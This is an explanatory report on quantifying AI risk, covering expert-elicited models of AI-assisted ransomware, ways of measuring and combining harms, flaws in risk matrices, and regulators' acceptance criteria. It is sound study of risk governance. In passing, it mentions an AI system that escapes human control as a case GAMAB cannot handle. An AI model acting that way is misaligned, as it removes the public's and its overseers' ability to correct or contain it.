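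The researchers then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to connect an AI model's abilities to the numbers in the chain. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each number, they asked what its value would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The benchmarks are sometimes a poor fit for the number being estimated. For example, the researchers tied the chance that a victim pays the ransom to Cybench, while acknowledging that neither benchmark is ideal for measuring negotiation.

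Experts provided the answers through the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four figures for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their figures privately, and the researchers combine the revised figures.

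The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The nine disagreed about whether AI would create more gangs. Some thought that people with weaker skills could now enter the business. Others replied that better code does not help with the main obstacle, which is being accepted by a criminal organisation. One such organisation had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

The ransomware scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, and the process can take up to a month of part-time work. The researchers therefore used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five security specialists, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

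A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram in which arrows link each quantity to the ones that influence it, with a rule for calculating each quantity's probability from those influences. Here the benchmark scores influence the number of gangs, their attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. If every step must succeed for an attack to work, the network multiplies the steps' probabilities. If either of two independent methods would be enough, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), so methods with a 30% and a 40% chance of working have a combined chance of 58%.

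Finally, a computer samples from the network by picking one expert at random, drawing a value from each of that expert's ranges and calculating the yearly damage. All the values in each calculation come from the same expert because somebody who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. The computer repeats this many thousands of times, which produces a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure.

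### What the method found

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of 2025 raised the risk above the baseline. They had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, which weakens this evidence. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The language model's rationale was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off some of the highest damages and lowered the average, so part of the fall comes from the method.

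Based on the language model's estimates, ransomware against smaller companies would most likely cause about $103 million in damage a year with 2025 AI. The 90% range ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. With an AI model that could solve all the benchmark tasks, the most likely figure was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The similarity between the first figure and the $102 million baseline does not show that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses, while the later figures are the peaks of sampled distributions.

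The human experts also assessed this scenario, so their estimates can be compared with the language model's. The model's probabilities for each step were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply too, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes no sense when the more capable AI can do everything the other can. If its estimates for the other eight scenarios were similarly low compared with what experts would give, those results are too low, although the nine experts could be wrong.

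The "2025 AI" in these results is now out of date. It is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and on an OpenAI coding agent that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have since overtaken both systems, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Mythos 5.2 the world's most powerful model. The estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably a better guide to the present than the 2025 estimates.

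Even in 2025, the conversion from scores to abilities was crude. The OpenAI agent had solved five BountyBench tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

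Other simplifications raise or lower the estimate. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no safeguards, and that defenders do not improve, both of which raise it. They leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers it. They also use experts' estimates of average damage, so they probably understate the risk where a few enormous attacks cause most of the harm.

### False precision

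Critics of such calculations can object that the numbers look more exact than they are. A board that reads the $102 million figure in a summary will not see the series of guesses behind the ten gangs. The experts' stated ranges do not fully solve this. Some experts who disagreed with most of their colleagues gave wider ranges, but others stayed just as confident. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. One alternative is to sort risks into broad bands, each covering a factor of ten or more, which makes the imprecision obvious.

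*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that vague words are worse than numerical estimates because nobody can show that a vague prediction is wrong. Almost any outcome would fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. But if assessors predict a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics hardly move, they have to look for the mistake.

Readers can also check the working behind an explicit estimate before any new data arrive, which they couldn't do if a report only called attacks "frequent". In one of the calculations behind the 200 yearly attempts per gang, Murray and colleagues took court records and other reports to suggest three or four successful attacks per member per year, or about 35 for a gang of ten. Assuming that 10% of attempts succeed, they arrived at 350 attempts. But their own figure for the success rate is 6.4%, which would imply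 about 550 attempts, more than their upper estimate of 500. They had reasons to prefer a lower number, mainly the limited working time of ten people, but using 550 instead of 200 would raise the baseline from $102 million to about $280 million.

The reply is convincing for ransomware, which happens often enough to produce statistics. But AI models and criminals' habits change at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of a rise in attacks AI has caused. If a catastrophe might happen once in a thousand years, nobody can check the estimate by waiting for the outcome. The researchers hope to test parts of their models by publishing predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. These tests could correct individual steps in a model, but they could not show that a step is missing.

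An estimate is also less misleading if it is always reported with its range. Suppose a regulator wanted to keep ransomware damage of this kind below $500 million a year. Judged only by the estimate of $103 million, the risk would seem comfortably under the limit, but with a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, it could easily be over. Disagreement about how much weight to give the upper end is partly disagreement about whether estimates can be free of values.

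### Updating the estimate after release

Assessors can keep correcting an estimate after an AI system is deployed. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a program that does this continuously. The program predicts how the system will behave and compares the prediction with what the system does. When the two differ, it updates its estimates of how much risk comes from the data, the hardware and the AI model. Each of the three has a risk budget, and the program changes how the system uses them to keep the total risk within the limit.

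If a nearby hospital closed and the clinic began to receive more serious messages, such a program might detect the change within days, while a yearly review could take months. But the program detects unexpected behaviour, which is different from harmful behaviour. If the software had misplaced messages about chest pain since its first day, the program might never flag the problem, because it would have learned to treat that pattern as normal.

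Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their program does not directly measure the harm or its probability, so someone must work out how its risk ratings relate to real injuries. At the clinic, for example, staff would still have to find out what happened to the patients whose messages were left waiting.

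## Measuring severity and combining unlike harms

Once the clinic's staff know what happened to the patients who waited, they still have to judge how bad each outcome was. The usual way to combine likelihood with severity is expected harm, which multiplies the probability *p* of each possible outcome by its severity *s* and adds up the results:

expected harm = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

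Unlike probabilities, severities have units. Suppose the software serves a million patients. At one serious harm per 50,000 patients, the health boards expect 20 serious harms a year, of which we can assume five are deaths and 15 are cases of lasting heart damage. They also expect 1,000 patients to spend a day in avoidable pain. To add these harms together, the boards must first express them all in the same unit.

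### Deaths, money and years of life

| Unit | What people measure | The value judgement it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | How many people die | All deaths count equally, and injuries count for nothing |
| Financial loss | Treatment costs, lost earnings, damaged property | Harm matters as much as it costs, so a retired patient's death may count for little |
| Value of a statistical life | What people will pay for a small cut in their risk of dying | Willingness to pay is a fair guide to how much a death matters |
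| Disability-adjusted life years | Years lost to early death, and years lived in poor health | A death at 30 is worse than one at 80, and a year of illness is worth some fraction of a year lost |

The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Richer people can pay more, so a government has to decide whether to use one figure for everybody.

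Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) are the years people lose by dying early plus the years they spend ill, with the years of illness multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Suppose each of the five people who died at the clinic lost 20 years of life, which makes 100 DALYs. If heart damage lasts 15 years and has a weight of 0.2, the 15 cases add 45. A thousand days of pain at a weight of 0.3 add less than one, so the total is about 146. If the weight for heart damage were 0.4, the total would be about 191, even though no patient would be sicker. Researchers get these weights by asking people to compare states of health. The answers are data, but someone has to decide whether to ask the public or people who live with the illness.

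A change of unit can make the same risk look larger or smaller. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, sustained throughout life, shortens average life expectancy by about one day, while a yearly risk of one in 1,000 shortens it by 1,153 days, or just over three years.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a common unit lets a developer set equally strict limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so divide its safety budget consistently. But the comparison then depends heavily on the exchange rate between money and lives. The baseline estimate of $102 million a year in ransomware damage is equivalent to about 10 deaths at $10 million each, or 51 at $2 million each. A developer that refuses to choose a rate still implies one if it pays for one safeguard and turns down another, though it may not know the rate or agree with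 it.

### Ten deaths a year or a small chance of a million

Suppose driverless lorries kill 10 people every year. A biology model usually causes no deaths, but each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody uses it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year in both cases. Over a century, the lorries will kill 1,000 people, while there is about a 99.9% chance that the biology model causes no deaths and a 0.1% chance that it is used to start an epidemic that kills a million.

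Hansson explains that expected harm is a good guide to such choices when chance evens out over many events. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will in fact die each year. Chance does not even out for a single rare event. A 0.1% chance of 50 deaths has an expected toll of 0.05 deaths, and a 10% chance of one death has an expected toll of 0.1, but nobody can know which option will kill fewer people this time. Considering many decisions together helps, but no group of decisions is large enough to even out the effect of a nuclear war.

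A decision-maker may therefore give large accidents extra weight. One method, which *Flood risk evaluation* attributes to Slijkhuis and colleagues (1997), adds a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the damage could vary:

risk = expected damage + *k* × standard deviation

The multiplier *k* ranges from 0 to 3. The lorries kill exactly 10 people every year in this example, so their standard deviation is zero and their score stays at 10 whatever *k* is. The biology model's standard deviation is about 3,162 deaths, so its score is 10 if *k* is 0, about 3,172 if *k* is 1, and about 9,497 if *k* is 3. Analysts can calculate the standard deviation from the probabilities, but they cannot derive *k* from them.

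Dutch nuclear regulation also sets disproportionately strict limits on accidents that kill many people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people must not exceed 1 in 100,000 divided by *N*², whereas a proportional rule would divide by *N*.

| Deaths | *N* | Dutch limit per year | Proportional limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
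| 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Under the proportional rule, the expected number of deaths at the limit is the same for every size of accident. Under the Dutch rule, it falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in accident size. On a graph of accident size against probability, with both axes in powers of ten, each rule is a straight line, which TU Delft describes by its slope and a base point that sets the limit for the smallest accidents. The slope is 1 for the proportional rule and 2 for the Dutch rule. Engineers can estimate where a reactor lies on the graph, but the slope reflects how much worse people think it is to lose 1,000 lives at once than one at a time.

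There are good reasons to think that one large disaster is worse than many small accidents that kill the same number of people. An epidemic can fill the hospitals, so that people die of other illnesses too, and a big enough disaster can destroy the institutions that would organise the recovery. Some of this is a question of measurement, because a complete estimate would already include the extra deaths. Only weight added beyond that estimate reflects an aversion to disasters. The argument against adding it is that each victim loses as much in a large accident as in a small one. If a government spends its budget on preventing one expected death from a disaster when the same money would have prevented ten on the roads, it accepts nine more expected deaths.

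The Dutch formula also gives odd results when applied far outside nuclear safety. For an event that kills a million people, it would allow a yearly probability of at most one in a million billion, and nobody could show that any technology meets that limit.

The Netherlands has not treated all its disasters this way. When the government was revising its flood policy, the existing standards rested largely on cost-benefit analysis and did not consider loss of life separately, according to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, written at the time. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, acknowledges that its conclusions depend heavily on its choice of yardstick, which is consistent with cost-benefit analysis.

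### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating expected harm. A risk matrix is a table with likelihood ratings along one side and severity ratings along the other, and each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. A team can fill one in during a meeting without exact figures, which makes it attractive for AI, where such figures are often guesswork.

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that each cell covers a wide range of risks. If "medium" means a probability of 1% to 10% and a toll of 10 to 100 deaths, the same cell can contain one hazard with 0.1 expected deaths and another with almost 10.

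A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. A simple one might count a probability above 50% and a toll above 50 deaths as high, then give high priority to hazards with two high ratings, medium to those with one, and low to those with none.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
| B | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
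| C | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

Hazard B has the most expected deaths, but the matrix gives it the lowest priority, so a manager who followed the matrix would address it last. Picking a hazard at random would give a one in three chance of starting with B. Cox found that a matrix can lead to such worse-than-random decisions when the more likely hazards are less severe. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* describes this inverse relationship between likelihood and severity as common in assessments of terrorism. It is probably common for AI too, since chatbots make small mistakes every day, but no chatbot has ever caused a pandemic.

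### Scores, boundaries and weights

Some organisations replace the words with numbers, usually from 1 to 5, and multiply the likelihood score by the severity score. The arithmetic looks like expected harm but can give quite different results. Suppose each step up a scale represents a tenfold increase, so that likelihood runs from 1 in 100,000 (a score of 1) to 1 in 10 (a score of 5), and severity runs from one death to 10,000. The following three hazards all have an expected harm of 0.1 deaths:

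| Hazard | Likelihood score | Severity score | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 chance of one death | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 deaths | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Adding the scores gives the right answer here because each point stands for a factor of ten. Multiplying them makes the middling hazard look almost twice as important as the catastrophe. This weighting is the opposite of the Dutch aversion to large accidents, and an organisation can adopt it unintentionally.

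The people who assign the scores add further errors. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu and colleagues, who found that people understand verbal ratings very differently even when they have guidance on what the words mean. It also cites an analysis by the consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of responses on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4, so in practice the scores of most hazards differ by at most one point.

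The threshold for counting something as a harm can change how often that harm appears in the same data. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified job candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. They compared the rates at which white and Black men were selected for the top 50. If a ratio of these rates below 0.8 counts as discrimination, it occurred in 55% of the hiring scenarios. When they applied a threshold of 0.666, which they derived from a test of statistical significance, to the same rankings, it occurred in 21%.

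When a score covers several kinds of harm, the weights act as exchange rates between them. Suppose a product scores 2 for privacy and 4 for safety, and a company approves anything with a weighted average below 2.5. With equal weights, the product scores 3.0 and fails. If privacy counts for 80% of the total, it scores 2.4 and passes. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell that somebody decided privacy matters four times as much as safety.

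Critics disagree about what to do. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements they contain. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) favours the quantitative methods that Hubbard and others have developed. These methods would fix the arithmetic errors, but they need probabilities and severities that assessors often don't have. A matrix is probably good enough to separate a spelling mistake from a power cut, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two serious hazards or deciding how much to spend on each.

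### Can 64 factors make the scores objective?

Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, try to improve the scores by replacing general impressions with 64 observable factors. Instead of asking how likely a biased decision is, assessors ask whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is, and how often bias incidents have happened before. As a rule of thumb, each risk starts with a score of 1 and gains a point for every relevant factor. For a leak of sensitive data, for example, three factors might increase the impact: many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data. The impact score is then at least 4 out of 5. The overall score also takes account of safety measures, or controls, which assessors rate from 1 to 5:

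risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

The factors do make some disagreements easier to settle. Two assessors with the same records should agree on whether anyone ran a bias test, and an auditor can check their answer later, which isn't possible with an overall impression that the risk of bias is "moderate".

But assessors still make much of the judgement when they decide which factors apply. They have to decide how many users are "many" and whether data can be very valuable without being very sensitive. If an assessor decides that those two data factors overlap and counts them once, the impact falls from 4 to 3 and the overall score falls by a quarter. Each factor adds one point, so a large number of users counts as much as highly sensitive data. That is a value judgement about how to weigh the number of people harmed against how badly each is harmed. The scale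 also reaches its maximum at four factors, so a fifth makes no difference. Murphy and Matthews let assessors depart from the rule of thumb, and say that ideally the ratings should come mainly from expertise and context.

The formula for controls is the weakest part. With a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5, the score is 2 if the controls rate 4, and doubles to 4 if they rate 3. If they rate 5, the score is zero whatever the impact, which implies that there is no residual risk. That is hardly ever true of an AI system. Controls with the worst possible rating still reduce the score by a fifth.

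Murphy and Matthews accept that some subjectivity will remain and that the framework needs testing in real organisations. A good test would have several teams score the same systems with and without the factors, then compare the scores with later incidents. Closer agreement between teams would not be enough to show that the framework works, since they might agree only because they were all using the value judgements built into it.

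### Who bears the harm

A total does not show how harm is distributed among patients. Suppose 100,000 of the clinic's million patients write in a second language, and the software is worse at recognising their urgent messages. If these patients suffer 15 of the 20 serious harms, their yearly risk is about one in 6,700, while everyone else's is one in 180,000. The average across all patients is still one in 50,000. Assessors can measure this difference if they record patients' languages, but a health board has to decide how much it matters.

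Hansson gives a starker example. Gas is leaking inside a chemical factory, and the manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion after fixing the leak. Or the manager can release the gas outside, where each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so minimising expected harm means sending him. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

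He makes a similar point about a polluting factory whose economic benefits to a whole country outweigh its total damage to health. The neighbours suffer all the damage but receive only a small share of the benefits. Under a calculation that adds up everyone's gains and losses, the factory is acceptable if the gains are large enough, no matter who gets them.

Assessors can respond by reporting the risk to the worst-affected group beside the total, and regulators can limit both. Some regulators also set stricter limits to protect particular groups. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* mentions US oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Supporters of these limits should acknowledge that they can require a company to spend money where it would save fewer lives than it would elsewhere.

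### Rights and totals

Some critics object to including certain harms in a total. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) lists eight problems with quantifying risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. One is that AI developers hold most of the evidence about harm, so outsiders struggle to check a measure. A measure can also leave out part of the right. For example, common privacy metrics treat privacy as anonymity or secrecy, but the right also protects people's freedom to form their own identity and to speak without fear of being watched.

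Orwat and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that a score on a scale suggests it is acceptable to violate a right to some degree, or for some people. They argue that accepting such a risk for some percentage of the population means accepting that those people do not have equal moral worth. If hiring software wrongly rejects 2% of applicants because of their ethnicity, its benefits to the other 98% do not make up for this.

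The argument is strongest when it is predictable who will be harmed. If the clinic uses the software knowing that it fails patients who write in a second language, it accepts worse protection for them than for other patients. The argument is weaker when everyone faces the same small chance of harm. A town that allows cars accepts that some pedestrians will die, but this does not mean it values those pedestrians less than other people.

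Hansson uses driving to show why rights cannot rule out every risk. If a person's right not to be killed prohibited any action with some chance of killing them, nobody could drive through their town, and human society would be impossible. So the right must allow actions when the probability of death is small enough. But he finds no principled way to set that threshold, because traditional theories of rights do not allow small violations. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Requiring everyone's consent doesn't work either, since each person could veto the others' cars and coal fires.

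Regulators also have limited staff and have to decide which systems to examine first. Orwat and colleagues describe setting these priorities as a main purpose of risk-based regulation, along with not stifling innovation too much, but they object that it gives less protection to people exposed to lesser risks. They also accept that many rights can be weighed against other aims under strict conditions, with the exception of human dignity. For most other rights, courts ask whether a restriction has a basis in law, is necessary for a legitimate aim, is proportionate, and leaves the core of the right intact, and whether a less intrusive method would work.

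These questions can lead to a different answer from a calculation of expected harm. Suppose the clinic could ask patients to tick a box if their message is urgent, and this worked almost as well as software that reads everything they write. The software might do better in a calculation because it prevents slightly more harm, but a court might still reject the software because the tick box intrudes less on patients' privacy. The court would still need evidence of how well the tick box works.

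A regulator can rank cases without declaring the lower-ranked ones acceptable. With ten inspectors and 500 complaints, it can start with the systems that affect the most people or do the gravest damage, while still treating every violation as unlawful. The distinction is real only if inspectors eventually reach the other complaints, because otherwise the ranking determines whose rights go unprotected.

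## How an acceptable level of risk is set

A regulator that ranks its cases still has to decide which risks to allow. In the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories compared the criteria that authorities around the world apply to dangerous cargo and installations. Habli argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) that whether an AI risk is acceptable depends partly on who bears it and what they get in return.

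Regulators and companies use six main kinds of acceptance criterion:

| Criterion | When the risk is acceptable | Ethical idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk threshold | The estimated risk is below a set limit | General welfare, or a minimum of protection for each person |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | Reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth | People who create a risk must keep trying to reduce it |
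| Best available technology | The company uses the most effective protection available | A duty to do one's best |
| GAMAB ("at least as good as what exists") | The new system is at least as safe overall as the old one | Change should not make people less safe |
| Consent | The people exposed understand the risk and agree to it | Each person's right to decide for themselves |
| Cost-benefit balance | The expected benefits outweigh the expected harms | The greatest total welfare |

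According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, people who choose a type of criterion rarely state the ethical view behind it. The paper links risk thresholds mainly with general welfare, because they concern outcomes rather than procedures or liberties. But a limit on the risk to any one person works like a right, since it applies even when everyone else would gain from exceeding it.

### Fixed limits and ALARP

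Aviation has one of the strictest limits. Under US guidance from 1988, failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year at exactly that limit, its operators could expect one such failure every 20 years.

Nuclear regulators often limit the chance of damage to the reactor core, which is easier to estimate than the number of people a leak would kill. The US regulator's objective is a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, while France imposes a limit of 1 in 100,000. A reactor with a risk of 1 in 50,000 would therefore meet the American objective but exceed the French limit. AI developers similarly set capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do rather than the harm that could result.

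A fixed limit is simple to apply once an estimate exists, but it gives a company no reason to improve after meeting it. An aircraft designer who has reached 0.9 in a billion could ignore a cheap part that would halve the risk. ALARP addresses this with two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk is below the lower limit, regulators normally ask for nothing more. Between the two, the company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

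The approach comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

The clinic software would fall between these limits, because five deaths a year among a million patients is an annual risk of 1 in 200,000. Suppose nurses could prevent four of those deaths by rereading every message that the software marks as not urgent, at a cost of $60 million a year. If a life is worth $10 million, the benefit is $40 million, so a health board that only compared costs with benefits would refuse to pay. Under ALARP, it would have to pay unless a cost of one and a half times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. That ratio probably doesn't count and a ratio of ten probably does, but the principle doesn't set a threshold between them.

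British nuclear inspectors therefore judge each plant individually. As Behrens and Özcan describe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the operator submits a safety case, in which it sets out the hazards and argues that the cost of reducing the risk further would be disproportionate. Critics of ALARP say that it is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The vagueness lets inspectors consider what is practical at a particular plant, but it also means that a company can't be sure in advance what they will demand.

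### Criteria without a fixed limit

A regulator who requires the best available technology checks what protection a company uses and does not need to know how much risk remains. This is attractive for AI because the remaining risk is hard to estimate. But if the best available defence against the theft of a model is weak, a developer can meet the requirement and still leave the public in serious danger. The developer also has to buy the defence even if the risk was tiny to begin with.

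GAMAB stands for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, meaning "overall at least as good". European railway rules contain a similar idea. According to the Federal Railroad Administration survey, a company can justify a significant change by comparing it with a similar existing system, following codes of practice, or estimating the risk explicitly.

The clinic software would pass if the nurses it replaced had harmed one patient in 40,000, as in the earlier comparison. But the test considers only the overall risk. With the software, patients who write in a second language had a one in 6,700 risk of harm. If the nurses had harmed these patients no more often than others, the software would make their risk about six times as high and still pass. GAMAB also assumes that people were right to accept the old system, and it offers no guidance when there is no old system to compare with, as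 with an AI system that escapes human control.

Consent works well when one patient decides about one operation, but badly for risks that spread to other people. An epidemic started with the help of an AI model, for example, would also kill people who had never heard of the model. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, so some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this helps, because people use different rules to decide under uncertainty, and nobody has shown that they would reach agreement.

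He proposes his own criterion, which starts from a person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, and considers when others may override that right. A larger benefit to somebody else does not justify overriding it, as with the polluting factory. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed would be too strict, since she could then forbid strangers to drive. But she does benefit from a system in which everyone, including her, may drive.

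Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. A person may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, while other people live beside the factory that makes the things she uses. Such a system could still be unjust if one class did all the dangerous work and was barely better off than it would be outside society. He therefore concludes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless the exposure is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her ...".

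To justify a risk of cyberattacks under this criterion, an AI developer would have to show that the people exposed to it, including those who never use AI, get a fair share of the benefits. Showing that its customers gain more than the victims lose would not be enough. Hansson calls the criterion preliminary, and people who agree with it could still disagree about what share is fair.

### Where the numbers come from

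For the risk to one person, many regulators use the same limit, a 1 in a million chance of death each year. They agree much less about large accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that in the Sandia survey, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The second figure is 100,000 times stricter. These are three of the rules in the survey, worked out for 1,000 deaths:

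| Rule | Unacceptable above | Acceptable or negligible below |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| US standard for liquefied gas plants | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Switzerland, hazardous installations and road tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Some of the difference comes from what each limit covers. The Swiss limit applies to one installation or to 100 metres of tunnel, while the British one applies to communities along a transport route. A 10-kilometre tunnel has 100 such sections, so its total risk could reach 1 in 10 million without exceeding the Swiss upper limit. That total would still be a thousandth of the British upper limit.

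Regulators set such numbers in three main ways. One is revealed preference, or inferring what people find acceptable from the risks they already take, such as driving. The US nuclear regulator used everyday risks in a related way in 1983. An American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000, and the regulator decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to this, or 5 in 10 million. The accident rate came from statistics, but the regulator chose the 0.1%, and choosing 1% instead would have made the limit ten times looser.

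The main objection is that the risks people accept may not be acceptable. People may not know how large a risk is, or may have no alternative. If a patient messages the clinic because nobody answers the phone, that doesn't show the software is safe enough. Hansson reports that the levels most often proposed for ignoring a risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. He presents them as levels that people accept, not as levels that are acceptable.

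A driver also chooses to drive and benefits from the journey, unlike somebody who happens to live near a reactor. Van de Poel notes in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) that studies of risk perception have found that people care about whether a risk is voluntary, who gets the benefits, whether the damage is repairable and how familiar the danger is. He thinks familiarity may be a poor reason to accept a risk, but regards voluntariness and fair distribution as legitimate ethical concerns. So even with a perfect record of people's behaviour, a regulator would need to separate the good reasons behind it from the bad ones before basing a limit on it.

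Most regulators seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. This is quick, and it keeps similar dangers under similar rules. But regulators can copy a limit without considering the reasons for it, which may not apply in the new setting.

Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia copied more carefully when they took their figures for trains carrying natural gas from the US standard for gas plants. That standard allows a yearly risk of death of up to 5 in 100,000 in ordinary public areas, but only 3 in 10 million at places that are hard to evacuate, such as schools and hospitals. Because a derailment leaves hardly anyone time to escape, they recommended treating a risk as clearly acceptable only below 3 in 10 million, whoever is exposed. For people who are not especially vulnerable, a regulator could allow up to 5 in 100,000 if the company showed that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable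 (ALARP). They also noted that their figures were in the middle of the range used elsewhere, but this is weaker support because the other regulators may have copied from one another.

Cost-benefit analysis is the least common method. Shipping regulators have used a version based on aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They calculated aviation companies' revenue per death, treating revenue as a measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. For example, if airlines earned $2 billion per death, a shipping business with revenue of $10 billion could be allowed five deaths.

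Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model made it. The Sandia researchers rejected cost-benefit analysis for gas trains because it puts a price on human life, and because a change in the economy could make an approved activity unacceptable. But any other limit also implies a price on human life. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that developers and regulators may need cost-benefit analysis for AI because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits whose limit they could copy.

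### Three trade-offs in one release decision

According to the paper, such an analysis involves three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safety measures, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. All three can affect a single decision. The figures in the following example are all invented.

A developer must decide whether to release a biology model that would speed up drug research and save 100 lives a year. There is also a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that somebody uses the model in an attack that kills 100,000 people, which makes 50 expected deaths a year. The experts' high estimate of that chance is 1 in 500, which makes 200 expected deaths a year. Checking every user's identity and purpose would reduce the risk by 60% but cost $600 million a year, the equivalent of 60 lives at $10 million each.

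The table gives the yearly balance in lives. Withholding the model scores zero. Each row after the first changes only one value judgement.

| Value judgement | Release without checks | Release with checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: a death caused counts the same as a death prevented, the cost of the checks counts in full, and the developer uses the best estimate | +50 | +20 | Release without checks |
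| A death caused counts three times as much as a death prevented | −50 | −20 | Withhold |
| The cost of the checks does not count | +50 | +80 | Release with checks |
| The developer uses the high estimate | −100 | −40 | Withhold |

In the second row, the developer instead gives each death three times the weight of a life saved, so the 50 expected deaths count as 150, which is more than the 100 lives saved. A developer might do this because many people think it is worse to help cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and because the victims of an attack might include people who would never have needed the new drugs.

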